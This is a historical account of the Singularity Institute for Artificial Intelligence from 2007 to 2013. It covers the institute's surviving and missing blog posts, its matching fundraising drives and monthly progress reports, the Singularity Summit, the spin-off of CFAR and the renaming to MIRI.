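# The Singularity Institute's blog and progress reports before it became MIRI (2007–2013)

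## The Singularity Institute, its blog and what survives of it

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was an American non-profit organisation that worked on the prospect of machines smarter than people and on how to make them good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute started a blog in May 2007 and changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. Part of the blog from before the name change is still on MIRI's website, intelligence.org.

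The founders first meant to build such a machine themselves. A note in *The Plan to Singularity*, a planning document by Yudkowsky, dates the institute's creation to July 2000 and outlines a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design, to be built by a private research team. The institute still planned to build its own AI four years later, when Emerson (2004), in its bulletin *The SIAI Voice*, gave the aim as "the world's first artificial general intelligence", meaning a program at least as capable as a human in every area. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. The institute's policy was to start no dangerous project until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. In the same issue, the institute sought $10,000 in matching funds towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky.

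By August 2011 the Singularity Institute had changed the wording. Its Strategic Plan from that month gave the mission as "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which leaves open who does the creating. The change is hard to date. As late as December 2009, in its fundraising post *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge*, the institute called creating AI a difficult undertaking and added, "We're in it for as long as it takes".

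Tyler Emerson, the bulletin's editor, became executive director in March 2004 and ran the institute until early 2009. Michael Vassar, who came from an online music licensing firm, succeeded him with the title of president. On 16 February 2009, in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), Vassar asked donors, volunteers and would-be researchers to write to him from then on. He led the institute until Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in late 2011.

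### Two early posts and the ideas in them

The best evidence for the blog's launch date from outside the institute is KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007), a notice dated 28 May. It told readers to expect research and outreach updates, videos, articles, papers, events, goals, and news of AI and cognitive science. The institute was raising money at the time. On 10 May, Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) relayed news of a $400,000 matching drive backed by Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal.

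The oldest surviving post, from July 2007, is Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence*. It describes the world of five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws, their prey had armour and venom, and the ancestors of humans had soft bodies and weak fingers. An observer could have given good reasons why these ancestors would never cut stone (they had no steel), let alone alter DNA (their fingers were far too big), but would have been wrong. Yudkowsky applies the story to people who doubt that an AI could do much over the internet without a robot body. He argues that they associate intelligence with a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, when charisma and money also come from the brain.

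The essay makes a good case that intelligence is a very general kind of power. It is weaker evidence about how fast a new machine mind would achieve things, since humans reached the Moon through many generations of shared work and a machine would not obviously repeat that alone or quickly.

The other early essay, "Three Major Singularity Schools", is about pace, and MIRI (2007) dates it to 30 September. The "Singularity" is, roughly, a future turning point that smarter-than-human intelligence brings about. Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were using the word for three different theses, and he gave each a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

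Accelerating Change is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version holds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can predict when AI will arrive.

The Event Horizon view comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who coined the term "Singularity". It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything past that point, just as you couldn't know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played as well as it did.

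The third school, the Intelligence Explosion, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky put himself in it. If intelligence produces technology, and technology can raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The strong claim uses an analogy from nuclear physics. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 further improvements of similar size, one improvement leads to about ten in all and the process dies out. If the average is even slightly above one, the process keeps growing. Yudkowsky expected it to go on until it met physical limits, producing minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones.

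He pointed out that the core claims support each other while the strong claims conflict. A forecast that extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim and is far too slow for the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. The essay sorts these positions without trying to prove any of them, and it doesn't estimate the average number of further improvements, on which the third school's strong claim depends.

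Friendly AI, the institute's own project, makes most sense in light of that third thesis, because if a system might improve itself faster than anyone could correct it, its goals have to be right before it starts. The institute's short definition of Friendly AI in December 2009 was AI that "acts benevolently because it holds goals aligned with human values". Yudkowsky later wrote on his website that the word "Singularity" had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and told readers to forget it.

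### The posts that remain

MIRI's blog listings on intelligence.org have fourteen entries for 2007 to 2011, thirteen of them identifiable. The oldest five are in the general listing, the next three are in the News category, and the newest six are in a later part of the general listing.

| Date | Post | Fundraising? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | "The Power of Intelligence" | no |
| July–September 2007 | An entry of which only an ellipsis shows | unknown |
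| 30 September 2007 | "Three Major Singularity Schools" | no |
| 16 February 2009 | Vassar introduces himself | no |
| 23 December 2009 | 2010 Singularity Research Challenge opens | yes |
| 1 March 2010 | 2010 challenge meets its goal | yes |
| December 2010 | Tallinn–Evans challenge opens | yes |
| Between December 2010 and July 2011 | Tallinn–Evans challenge meets its goal | yes |
| 22 July 2011 | Summer 2011 challenge opens | yes |
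| July–August 2011 | New website, IntelligenceExplosion.com | no |
| 26 August 2011 | Strategic Plan | no |
| After 26 August 2011 | Summer challenge meets its goal | yes |
| Late 2011 | Question-and-answer interview on core ideas | no |
| Late 2011 | Winter fundraiser opens, goal $100,000 | yes |

Seven of the fourteen surviving posts are fundraising notices. Nothing survives from between the end of September 2007 and the middle of February 2009, though the institute was active then. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, recalled that in 2008 it helped to fund OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. The count of fourteen may be too low, because from December 2009 to July 2011 it covers only the News category and could have missed surviving posts in other categories.

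### Three matching challenges

The institute ran three matching challenges between December 2009 and August 2011. In a matching challenge, a few large donors promise to match public donations made before a deadline, dollar for dollar, up to a limit.

Five sponsors put up $100,000 for the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge, which ran to 28 February 2010. Unusually, donors could assign their money to particular grant proposals, and the institute publicly committed to funding any proposal that received its full sum. According to *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), a blog post aimed at utilitarians, anyone giving $1,000 or more could also approach Anna Salamon of the institute about a new research topic. Most donors seem not to have cared much about choosing, since a tally in the Less Wrong thread *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge* shows $78,455 of the $100,000 going to the general fund.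 (Less Wrong is the discussion site on rationality that Yudkowsky started in 2009.) The institute reported in *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) that the drive reached its goal on the last day.

Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile software startup, were the only backers of the next drive. According to MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, they would match gifts up to $125,000 until 20 January 2011. The summer 2011 challenge had the same limit, a deadline of 31 August and many more backers, including Thiel's PayPal colleague Luke Nosek and someone listed only as "Clippy". Both drives met their goals, for a total of $250,000 each.

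If the notices are right, the three drives raised $350,000 from the public and another $350,000 from the backers. These sums were far larger than the $10,000 appeal of 2004, but some of the people were the same, including Evans, who gave $7,000 in the spring of 2004 and backed all three drives. The notices don't show how much of the backers' money the institute would have received anyway, so we can't tell from them whether a donor's dollar really did "double".

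Because the institute wrote no monthly reports before December 2011, these appeals are also the fullest surviving accounts of its work, though it wrote them to persuade. In the Tallinn–Evans notice it listed over a dozen presentations at half a dozen conferences in 2010, and a Visiting Fellows programme that brought researchers in for two or three months at a time. In the summer 2011 notice it claimed seven research papers since the start of 2010, including Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory", and said it had helped the philosopher David Chalmers with a paper on the Singularity. It also promised a document setting out the open research problems in Friendly AI.

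### Posts that have gone missing

In his first post as president, Vassar told supporters about software that would combine a user's judgments about future technologies and expose inconsistencies among them. The institute released it ten months later as *The Uncertain Future*. Users entered their own probabilities for various technological developments, and the program calculated what these implied for, among other things, the arrival of strong AI or whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). The notes accompanying the program's code cite a release announcement dated 12 December 2009 on the institute's blog, then at singinst.org.

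That announcement is not in the current listings. In the general listing, the challenge of 23 December 2009 directly follows Vassar's introduction, and MIRI's News category has the same gap. The archive therefore contains the promise of the tool but no sign that the institute delivered it.

The blog has also clearly lost a post advertising a Capital One credit card, which would send the institute $50 after the holder's first purchase and 1% of most spending after that. A subscriber's copy of the blog's email feed, headed by the Singularity Institute's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), contains both the challenge and the credit card post, dated 22 July 2011. The page for that day at MIRI (2011) has only the challenge.

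Two more posts are probably gone, though only the News category is available to check for the period when they appeared. *everything-list and the Singularity* (Dai, 2010) linked to a post of 3 March 2010 announcing that the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark had joined the advisory board. Michael Anissimov, who had been the institute's advocacy director, posted an appeal in the last days of the 2010 challenge, with $11,840 still to raise. There are copies of the appeal in the Less Wrong thread and in Discover's *Ends today. Last Chance to Contribute to 2010 Singularity Research Challenge!* (2010).

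Because of these losses, the lack of surviving posts from 2008 is no evidence that the blog was idle that year, and even less that the institute was. The share of fundraising notices likewise describes only the surviving posts. Two of the four missing posts were also about raising money, so adding them leaves the share at half, but four posts that outsiders happened to copy or link to are hardly a fair sample.

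### Names changed after the fact

Some of the surviving posts no longer have their original wording. Tallinn backed the challenge of December 2010 and supplied a statement for its announcement. A copy made on Less Wrong that month reads "the importance of SIAI's work cannot be overestimated". In the version now on the institute's own page, he praises "MIRI's work", although the institute didn't adopt that name until two years later.

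Similar changes appear throughout the archive. Vassar's 2009 post mentions a "MIRI-Canada Academic Prize", which looks like the result of a wholesale replacement of the old abbreviation. In "The Power of Intelligence", from 2007, venture capitalists now ask what will happen if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name adopted in 2013, "successfully builds a true AI". Muehlhauser (2012) signs the July 2012 newsletter as executive director under the new name, which the organisation had not yet taken. The page for the newsletter of 9 January 2013 also uses the later name, but the December 2012 newsletter keeps the old one, so the replacement was not complete.

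Readers cannot recover the originals just by swapping the names back. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) differs from the emailed copy of the announcement inside a quotation from Thiel, where the institute's name stood in square brackets. There are smaller edits too. "2011 has been a huge year" became "The year 2011 has been huge", a pointer to a progress bar disappeared, and the surname of the backer Johan Edström became "Edsträm". The current page for the 2010 challenge is missing a whole sentence, quoted in Khan's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, in which the institute said it had put more detail of its work online than ever before.

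Outside copies may also have been altered, even where they keep some of the old wording. The 2004 bulletin survives in a mailing-list archive that software generated in July 2013. That copy gives Emerson an email address at intelligence.org, a domain the institute did not yet use in 2004. The Less Wrong copy of the Tallinn–Evans notice has the same anachronism, even though it keeps "SIAI" throughout.

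Dates seem more reliable, at least where they can be checked against another source. The Strategic Plan is now online as MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), but the page's address still contains the old name, and a supporters' discussion, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), preserves the original link with its date, 26 August 2011. The archive is decent evidence that the institute published a given post at about a given time. A reader needs a copy from the time to confirm what the institute then called itself or the exact words of a donor.

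## What the institute reported each month, December 2011 to January 2013

Luke Muehlhauser became executive director of the Singularity Institute in November 2011, seven months after he arrived as an intern. Supporters kept telling him that they believed in the mission but had no idea what the staff were doing. A questioner called Bugmaster complained that the institute didn't submit its work to its peers and either did no research on general AI or kept it secret, and asked what it actually did. The exchange still appears in MIRI's News listing.

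Muehlhauser answered questions in two public Q&As, posted a list of open research problems, and then started a monthly progress report. "We haven't done a good job of communicating our progress to our supporters," he admitted in the first report. The institute published six reports from December 2011 to May 2012 and replaced them with a newsletter in July.

### The plan behind the reports

The institute already had twenty numbered goals against which to measure its progress. They were grouped under three strategies in its *Strategic Plan* (2011), which opens with a letter from Michael Vassar, then president. Four goals concerned solving research problems in Friendly AI, nine concerned attracting people and money, and seven concerned running the organisation better.

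An outsider could check whether the institute had done some of these, such as publishing its tax returns or having five independent board members. Others, such as cultivating Less Wrong "as a resource", would be hard to fail. None had a date, though the plan named four priorities for 2011–2012: public-facing research, outreach and fundraising, a more effective organisation, and the Singularity Summit.

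The plan also said that if funding held steady, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and return to Friendly AI research. If fundraising grew by $500,000, the institute would hire two more full-time researchers, offer large prizes for solving important problems, and run a summer programme for gifted young mathematicians and programmers. The institute described the plan's release as a step towards transparency and asked supporters to comment, according to MIRI. One of the plan's goals was to communicate more regularly with donors, and the monthly reports later helped to meet it.

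### The first report

The institute posted its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) on 16 January 2012, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. The report has seventeen headings, and Muehlhauser credits most of the work to particular people. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, spent the month preparing the 2012 Summit. Michael Anissimov, the media director, worked on a new website and wrote thank-you notes to hundreds of past donors. Louie Helm, the director of development, finished a donor database. Anna Salamon and Yudkowsky were planning a separate organisation to teach rationality, and Carl Shulman was writing two papers with outside co-authors.

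Google had been donating search advertising worth $10,000 a month, and Helm and others spent months adjusting the adverts until the institute qualified for $40,000 worth a month. Muehlhauser did not say how many visitors or donors the advertising brought in, but the $40,000 figure appeared again in the July 2012 fundraising appeal and the January 2013 newsletter.

He also announced a new treasurer, Jesse Liptrap, and said this meant someone outside the organisation was watching its finances closely. Liptrap was a long-time donor and friend of the institute, so his oversight offered some protection against careless bookkeeping but was not an independent audit.

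That month, Yudkowsky completed a proposal for his first book, *The Science of Changing Your Mind*. Muehlhauser wrote three articles for Less Wrong and six chapters of *Facing the Singularity*, his online introduction to the subject. The institute also completed its 2010 Form 990, the yearly return that US charities file with the tax authority. The three research papers on the list were still in progress, as were the website, the annual report and the Summit.

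Supporters could read the articles themselves, but they had to trust Muehlhauser on much of the rest. For example, he predicted that Shulman and Salamon's work with the "optimal philanthropy" movement, which tries to direct donations to where they do the most good, would bring significant funding in the coming years.

### January to May 2012

The reports soon shrank, from nine headings each in January and February 2012 to seven each in April and May. From January onwards, they repeated, with little change, a vague entry saying that staff had talked to "dozens of advisors, supporters, and collaborators".

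In January 2012, staff spent dozens of hours discussing which futures to aim for and what the institute should do next, and at one point consulted more than a dozen mathematicians. The only result in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012) is that opinions seemed more unified than before. Vassar officially left the presidency for his new company, Personalized Medicine, though the institute's team page still listed him as president until a Less Wrong reader noticed. Four people, including Paul Christiano, became research associates, outside researchers who coordinate their work with the institute. The Visiting Fellows programme restarted on a smaller scale, with one or two guests at a time.

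In February the institute gave the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 to write a paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of rational choice. According to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012), it also decided, on Helm's advice, that contractors and volunteers, mostly working remotely, should eventually work most of the institute's total hours. This would free the core staff for work only they could do.

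By April, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012), these remote workers were reformatting old papers, summarising literature and "hunting down predictions of AI". The search for predictions led to a study by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala, which drew on 257 predictions gathered by the Singularity Institute's researchers, 95 of them about when AI would arrive. Many forecasters had put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whether they were writing in the 1950s or the 2000s, and experts did not seem to predict any better than other people.

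In April the institute also reported on SPARC, a camp for mathematically gifted high-school students. It closely resembles the summer programme that the 2011 plan had made conditional on another $500,000. The staff hoped it would help them find young mathematicians for their own research.

Other projects were slower. In MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011), the institute expected its new website in the first quarter of 2012. A designer was programming it in December, Anissimov was still working on it in May, and it was live by the July newsletter. The annual report was also unfinished in May, and neither the July nor the August newsletter mentions it. Shulman and Armstrong's paper on arms races and intelligence explosions was in progress in December and January, but the reports for February, April and May don't mention it.

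The last report, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, May 2012* (2012), lists no finished research paper, though Muehlhauser was working on several with about a dozen collaborators. The month's completed work was mostly shorter writing, including his series on the cost of particular projects to reduce AI risk and a guide to running Less Wrong meetups. Because papers take a long time to write, the phrase "continued to work on" could describe a productive month or a stalled one.

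### What counted as research

The March report, posted on 6 April, opened with the "fun fact" that the institute's research fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed papers due out in 2012 than in all earlier years combined (MIRI, 2012).

The eight papers due in 2012 were compared with a low total of five from 2000 to 2011, four of them by Yudkowsky. Counting only papers by staff, each period had four. Three of the four staff papers due in 2012 then slipped to 2013, and only Shulman's, written with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, came out on time.

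Even so, the claim still held, because other papers appeared and the final total for fellows and associates was again eight. New recruits wrote or co-wrote five of the eight. Three were by Sotala, who became a research fellow only late in 2012, and two were by Bill Hibbard, whom the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) introduces as a new associate. Without Hibbard's papers the count would still be six against five. Research fellows alone tied at four each, and Sotala wrote or co-wrote three of the four new papers.

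Muehlhauser described the papers as "forthcoming" in April, but in August he wrote that the institute "has" more publications in 2012 than in all earlier years. By January 2013 he was adding that journals and publishers had delayed some of the papers.

The institute's unpublished work caused more argument. In the first report, Muehlhauser listed "unpublished research" on about a dozen subjects, from population ethics to nuclear extinction risks, and explained that most research takes one to three years to reach print, if it ever does. A later list, probably from the original February report, included connectomics (the mapping of connections in the brain), the neuroscience of concepts, and the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. A Less Wrong reader who found this fascinating asked when the results would come out.

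The institute's side replied that most of this research meant finding out what was already known, so that staff could apply it to questions about AI risk. They plausibly knew something new to science only on nuclear risk. Another reader objected that this was a literature review, and that non-experts who say they are researching the Riemann hypothesis sound like cranks. The institute's defender answered that "research" normally covers reading as well as original work. Others pointed out that the monthly reports read like lists of achievements, so people would naturally take "research" to mean original work.

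The critics had the stronger argument. Reading widely is a sensible way to prepare for work on AI risk, but a donor can't tell from a list of subjects whether someone spent an afternoon or a month on each, or learned anything useful. One reader suggested removing the Riemann hypothesis from the report. Neither the January nor the February page now has an "unpublished research" entry, so the institute may well have taken the advice.

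A claim in the December 2012 newsletter is slightly better because it concerns a definite result. Four researchers had spent a week in November on a mathematical problem in Friendly AI, and they estimated that their result was worth one to three papers if published. However, they were judging their own work, and the details were still to come.

### A year against the plan

MIRI's archive listing has no progress report for June. Two posts about the summer fundraiser follow the May report, and then the newsletters begin, which the institute emailed to subscribers and also posted on the blog. The first newsletter, from MIRI (2012), contains news of the institute's work, a donation appeal, a donor profile, a Summit video and links to stories about robots. The new format was friendlier, but it dropped the regular entry on continuing projects, which had been the easiest way to spot a project that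 was running late.

Muehlhauser partly made up for this at the end of July by publicly reviewing all twenty goals of the 2011 plan. He recalled hoping to achieve most of them by the end of 2012.

| Goal in the 2011 plan | Muehlhauser's account in mid-2012 |
|---|---|
| Clarify open research problems | Partly done; a fuller series by Yudkowsky due in late August |
| Recruit researchers | Done: half a dozen associates, nearly a dozen remote researchers |
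| Solve problems in Friendly AI theory | A long-term goal, never meant for 2012 |
| Estimate current AI risk | Little done, partly for lack of money |
| Continue the Summit | Done, with corporate sponsors; financing for a European one fell through |
| Cultivate Less Wrong | All five subgoals met |
| Produce academic work | Exceptionally good progress, though much more needed |
| Build ties with allied communities | Done, mostly out of sight |
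| Expand volunteering | Two to five times more work a month, by his estimate |
| Improve the websites | Done, but without the planned videos and articles for other sites |
| Apply for grants | Postponed until the institute was in better order |
| Reach the wider public | Little done; Yudkowsky's books on hold |
| Improve relations with donors | Done |
| Help to start a rationality organisation | Done |
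| Follow charity guidelines on transparency | Six of nine subgoals met; five-member independent board dropped |
| Give new staff an orientation | In progress |
| Secure lines of credit | Done |
| Earn more on reserves | Started, with a savings account |
| Set standards for staff | Work logs kept, job descriptions dropped |
| Advertise jobs | Done |

By this account, the institute met about half its goals and partly met most of the rest. It did worst on its four research goals. Only recruitment was clearly a success, and hiring researchers is just a step towards solving problems in Friendly AI. In late September a Less Wrong reader was still asking what had happened to Yudkowsky's series on open problems.

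Muehlhauser thought the institute was somewhat behind where he had hoped, largely because so much effort had gone into the new Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). The institute had also been in bad shape when he and Helm arrived in 2011, and fixing it took time and money without exciting donors, who wanted to see more research on Friendly AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell quotes Muehlhauser agreeing with Karnofsky's complaints about "past organizational competence".

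Donors who read only the newsletter got a more favorable account. In MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser linked to the full comparison but reprinted only the end, where he marked all four priorities for 2011–2012 with "Check". One of these was "Outreach / education / fundraising", although in the full version he had called fundraising a challenge and mentioned a donor who never paid a $46,000 pledge. The earlier summer fundraising appeal was even more selective. It claimed that the institute had achieved most of its near-term goals and listed eleven successes and no misses.

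### Fundraising and its deadlines

The winter appeal of 2011–12 opened on 27 December with a goal of $100,000 and a deadline of 20 January. Four days before that deadline, Muehlhauser reported that it had raised just over $40,000. By the January report, posted on 5 February, the institute had moved the deadline to 20 February and was about $30,000 short of its goal. The appeal raised $143,048.84 from 101 donors, according to MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012), so roughly half arrived in the last fifteen days. In that notice, the institute said the drive lasted 56 days and did not mention the original deadline.

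The summer drive of 2012 needed no extension. Jaan Tallinn, Tomer Kagan, Alexei Andreev and Brandon Reinhart offered to match gifts up to $150,000 until 31 July, according to MIRI (2012), and donors reached the limit on the evening of 29 July. Kagan had joined the institute's board in December 2011. The institute announced that the resulting $300,000 would fund its own operations, but that can't be quite right, because donors could earmark gifts and their matching money for CFAR, and at least one person gave CFAR $6,000.

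The newsletter that announced this success also included an interview with Robin Powell, who had given $200 a month since August 2004, sometimes at real personal sacrifice. Muehlhauser put Powell's total at more than $20,000, although eight years at that rate comes to $19,200. Powell was the institute's eighth-largest publicly listed donor, which suggests that it had few large donors, at least among those willing to be named.

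In December 2012, as the institute announced a shift from movement-building to research, it opened another drive, which would match up to $115,000 in donations. That month's newsletter gave a deadline of 5 January. By 9 January the drive had raised $93,000, and MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) gave a deadline of 20 January. Donors met the goal by the new date, for a total of $230,000 with the matching money, according to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013). As in the previous winter, the drive succeeded only because the institute had extended the deadline, and the closing notice again didn't mention the extension.

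## The Summit, the rationality centre and the new name

The institute's winter 2012 fundraising drive opened on 6 December, the same day Singularity University announced it had bought the Singularity Summit, the institute's yearly conference. By then the institute had moved its rationality teaching into a separate organisation, and eight weeks later it changed its name.

### Seven Summits

The institute founded the Summit in 2006 with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, and held the first one at Stanford University, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a web page with recordings from every year. A typical Summit lasted two days and had about 25 speakers.

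| Year | Place | Some of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford University | Nick Bostrom on AI and existential risk; the environmentalist Bill McKibben on "being good enough" |
| 2007 | San Francisco Bay Area | Yudkowsky on the challenge of Friendly AI; the roboticist Rodney Brooks on the Singularity as a period, not an event |
| 2008 | San Francisco Bay Area | Kurzweil in debate with the science writer John Horgan; Marshall Brain on robots and unemployment |
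| 2009 | New York | David Chalmers on simulation; Anna Salamon on shaping the intelligence explosion |
| 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis on neuroscience and general AI; the magician James Randi on scientific consensus |
| 2011 | New York | David Ferrucci on IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson; Yudkowsky on open problems in Friendly AI |
| 2012 | San Francisco | Steven Pinker on the history of violence; Stuart Armstrong on predictions of AI |

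The Summit's programme drifted away from AI. In 2007 most of the talks were about AI or the Singularity, including one by Yudkowsky on the three schools of thought he wrote about on the blog that year. The 2012 talks included Temple Grandin on different kinds of thinking and Carl Zimmer on viruses, and Yudkowsky isn't in the listing. Famous speakers on popular subjects presumably attracted people who would never have paid to hear about Friendly AI, but the institute's largest public event had less and less to do with its mission.

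The institute raised Summit ticket prices as the date approached and used its newsletters to remind readers of the next increase. In August 2012, MIRI advertised two-day tickets as "still only $635" until the 15th. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) listed the Summit first, after Muehlhauser's greeting.

### New York, 2009

In a press release of 16 July 2009, the Singularity Institute (2009) promised "the world's most eminent experts" on forecasting, venture capital, consciousness and life extension at the Summit. It quoted Kurzweil calling the Summit "the premier conference on the Singularity" and introduced him as an inventor and author, without mentioning that he had helped found the conference.

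Seven of the eight speakers in the release also appear in MIRI's later listing. The exception is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies how well experts predict events. He may have dropped out, or there may be no recording of him.

*Machine Intelligence*, a Forbes article (Myers, 2009), roughly confirmed the size of the audience, reporting that more than 800 people attended. A weekend ticket cost $498. Two London hedge fund managers told Myers they had flown in because the Singularity was vital to their long-term investing. Myers also quoted Ariel Rabkin, a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had stayed away, as saying that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. One student's colleagues are a small sample, but the institute needed to win over people like them because it hoped to influence how researchers built AI.

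Ari Schulman attended the event and covered it for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal often critical of futurism. He found the first day's talks dry, too short for their technical detail, and often only loosely related to the Singularity. Many speakers seemed to have added something about the Singularity to the beginning and end of a talk they had given elsewhere. Schulman thought Chalmers's talk was by far the best because it dealt directly with whether the Singularity would happen. He enjoyed Jürgen Schmidhuber's talk on the algorithms behind creativity, though he considered it "mostly bunk".

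Kurzweil spoke last that day and ran twenty minutes over, the only speaker to exceed his time. Schulman wrote in The New Atlantis that he resembled "the king descending after the play to render his judgment". Schulman concluded that the Summit was "rather conventional" for such a revolutionary movement, and that many people seemed most excited during the breaks. A blogger reprinted this conclusion in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009). The criticism of the talks would not necessarily have bothered the institute, because much of what it wanted from the conference was for supporters, donors and possible recruits to talk to each other.

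### San Francisco, 2010

The next year's promotion was more ambitious. A notice on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation (2010), a charity concerned with threats to human survival, advertised a Summit in a 1,100-seat hotel ballroom. Tickets cost $485 until 1 July, $585 until August and $685 after that. Students got $100 off, and anyone could get $100 off for each full-price buyer they referred, so a student who referred four by the end of June could attend free.

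The notice also described the ticket as "a tax-deductible donation to SIAI", almost all of which would support research and academic work. Both claims are hard to believe. American donors can generally deduct only the part of a payment that exceeds the value of what they get in return, and ticket holders got a two-day conference. The institute also had to pay for the event before any ticket money could go to research.

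The press release, which a supporter copied into *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), described the Summit as "the only conference on the topic". Vassar said in the release that the focus that year would shift to neuroscience, bioscience and the enhancement of human intelligence. Eight of the eleven speakers it named are in MIRI's listing. The brain researchers Allan Snyder and Joe Tsien and the physicist Anita Goel are missing, but the listing is incomplete. It also lacks a talk called "Replacing Our Bodies", which a journalist later found on the programme.

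Reported attendance was over 600, a little more than half the seats. MIRI claims on its page that the Summit "regularly attracts over 800", which fits 2009 much better than 2010. Some press coverage was flattering nonetheless. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* called the Summit "the world's leading forum for serious discussion of incredible things", although the newspaper also asked in the headline whether futurists were leading everyone towards a "nerdocalypse".

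### How DeepMind's founders reached Thiel

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit, though the press release mentioned neither. They were about to found DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a profile for the magazine 1843, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference. In his talk, Hassabis argued that AI researchers should borrow the brain's general methods of processing information without copying its physical wiring. The DeepMind logo on his first slide was the company's first public appearance. Thiel later invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

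Hodson relied mostly on anonymous sources, and Hassabis refused to be interviewed, so the claim about his motive is second-hand. A more recent account supports the main point. According to *Book Review*, a post on the Millicosm blog, Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind, that Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The book's publisher advertises "unprecedented access".

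The pitch itself may have happened elsewhere. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) cites a New York Times report that Hassabis won Thiel over at a party in Thiel's home by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. The accounts are consistent if the party took place around the time of the Summit. They give good reason to think the conference helped DeepMind find its first large investor, though Hassabis was determined enough that he might have reached Thiel some other way.

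This was an awkward success for the institute. It ran the Summit partly to spread concern about the dangers of advanced AI, and the best-known result was money for a company that set out to build advanced AI. Thiel had been open about his priorities. Hodson writes that Thiel said at the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

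The institute had also been teaching people to reason better, and it decided to hand this work to a new organisation. In the progress report for December 2011, the project was still called "Rationality Org". It then became "Rationality Group", and the institute announced the final name, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), in the report for April 2012.

The institute gave two reasons for the split. Outsiders found it confusing that one organisation worked on both AI risk and human rationality under one name. A separate organisation might also bring in new money for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). The second reason suggests that the institute still expected CFAR to help its cause. The April report also linked SPARC, the camp where the institute hoped to find researchers, to the new organisation.

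CFAR held its first summer "minicamp" in May 2012. MIRI said it "surpassed our expectations and was very positively received" and promised details later. According to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), the centre ran five workshops that year, including SPARC and one for entrepreneurs, and released an early version of a smartphone app called The Credence Game. This list of activities doesn't show whether CFAR's students reasoned better afterwards.

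CFAR had a separate name before it had separate finances. In August 2012 the institute was still asking its own donors to help "finish launching CFAR". In December it told them that CFAR would soon hold its own fundraiser, and by January 2013, according to MIRI, CFAR was a separate charity "running entirely from its own funding". Anna Salamon left the institute's research staff to become CFAR's executive director, but the two organisations stayed close. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the organisation's tax filings, lists Salamon among MIRI's directors from 2015 onwards.

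### Selling the Summit

Singularity University, a separate organisation that Kurzweil co-founded, first approached the institute about the Summit in late 2011, around the time Vassar stepped down as the institute's leader. The deal closed a year later. Muehlhauser gave Vassar much of the credit for making the conference worth buying and described the sale as "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit".

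Singularity University (2012) announced in a press release that it would expand the Summit to cover the subjects it taught, from robotics and energy to entrepreneurship and design. The institute would help produce the conference "in some succeeding years". MIRI's page still describes the Summit as a joint production of the two organisations but lists no Summits after 2012.

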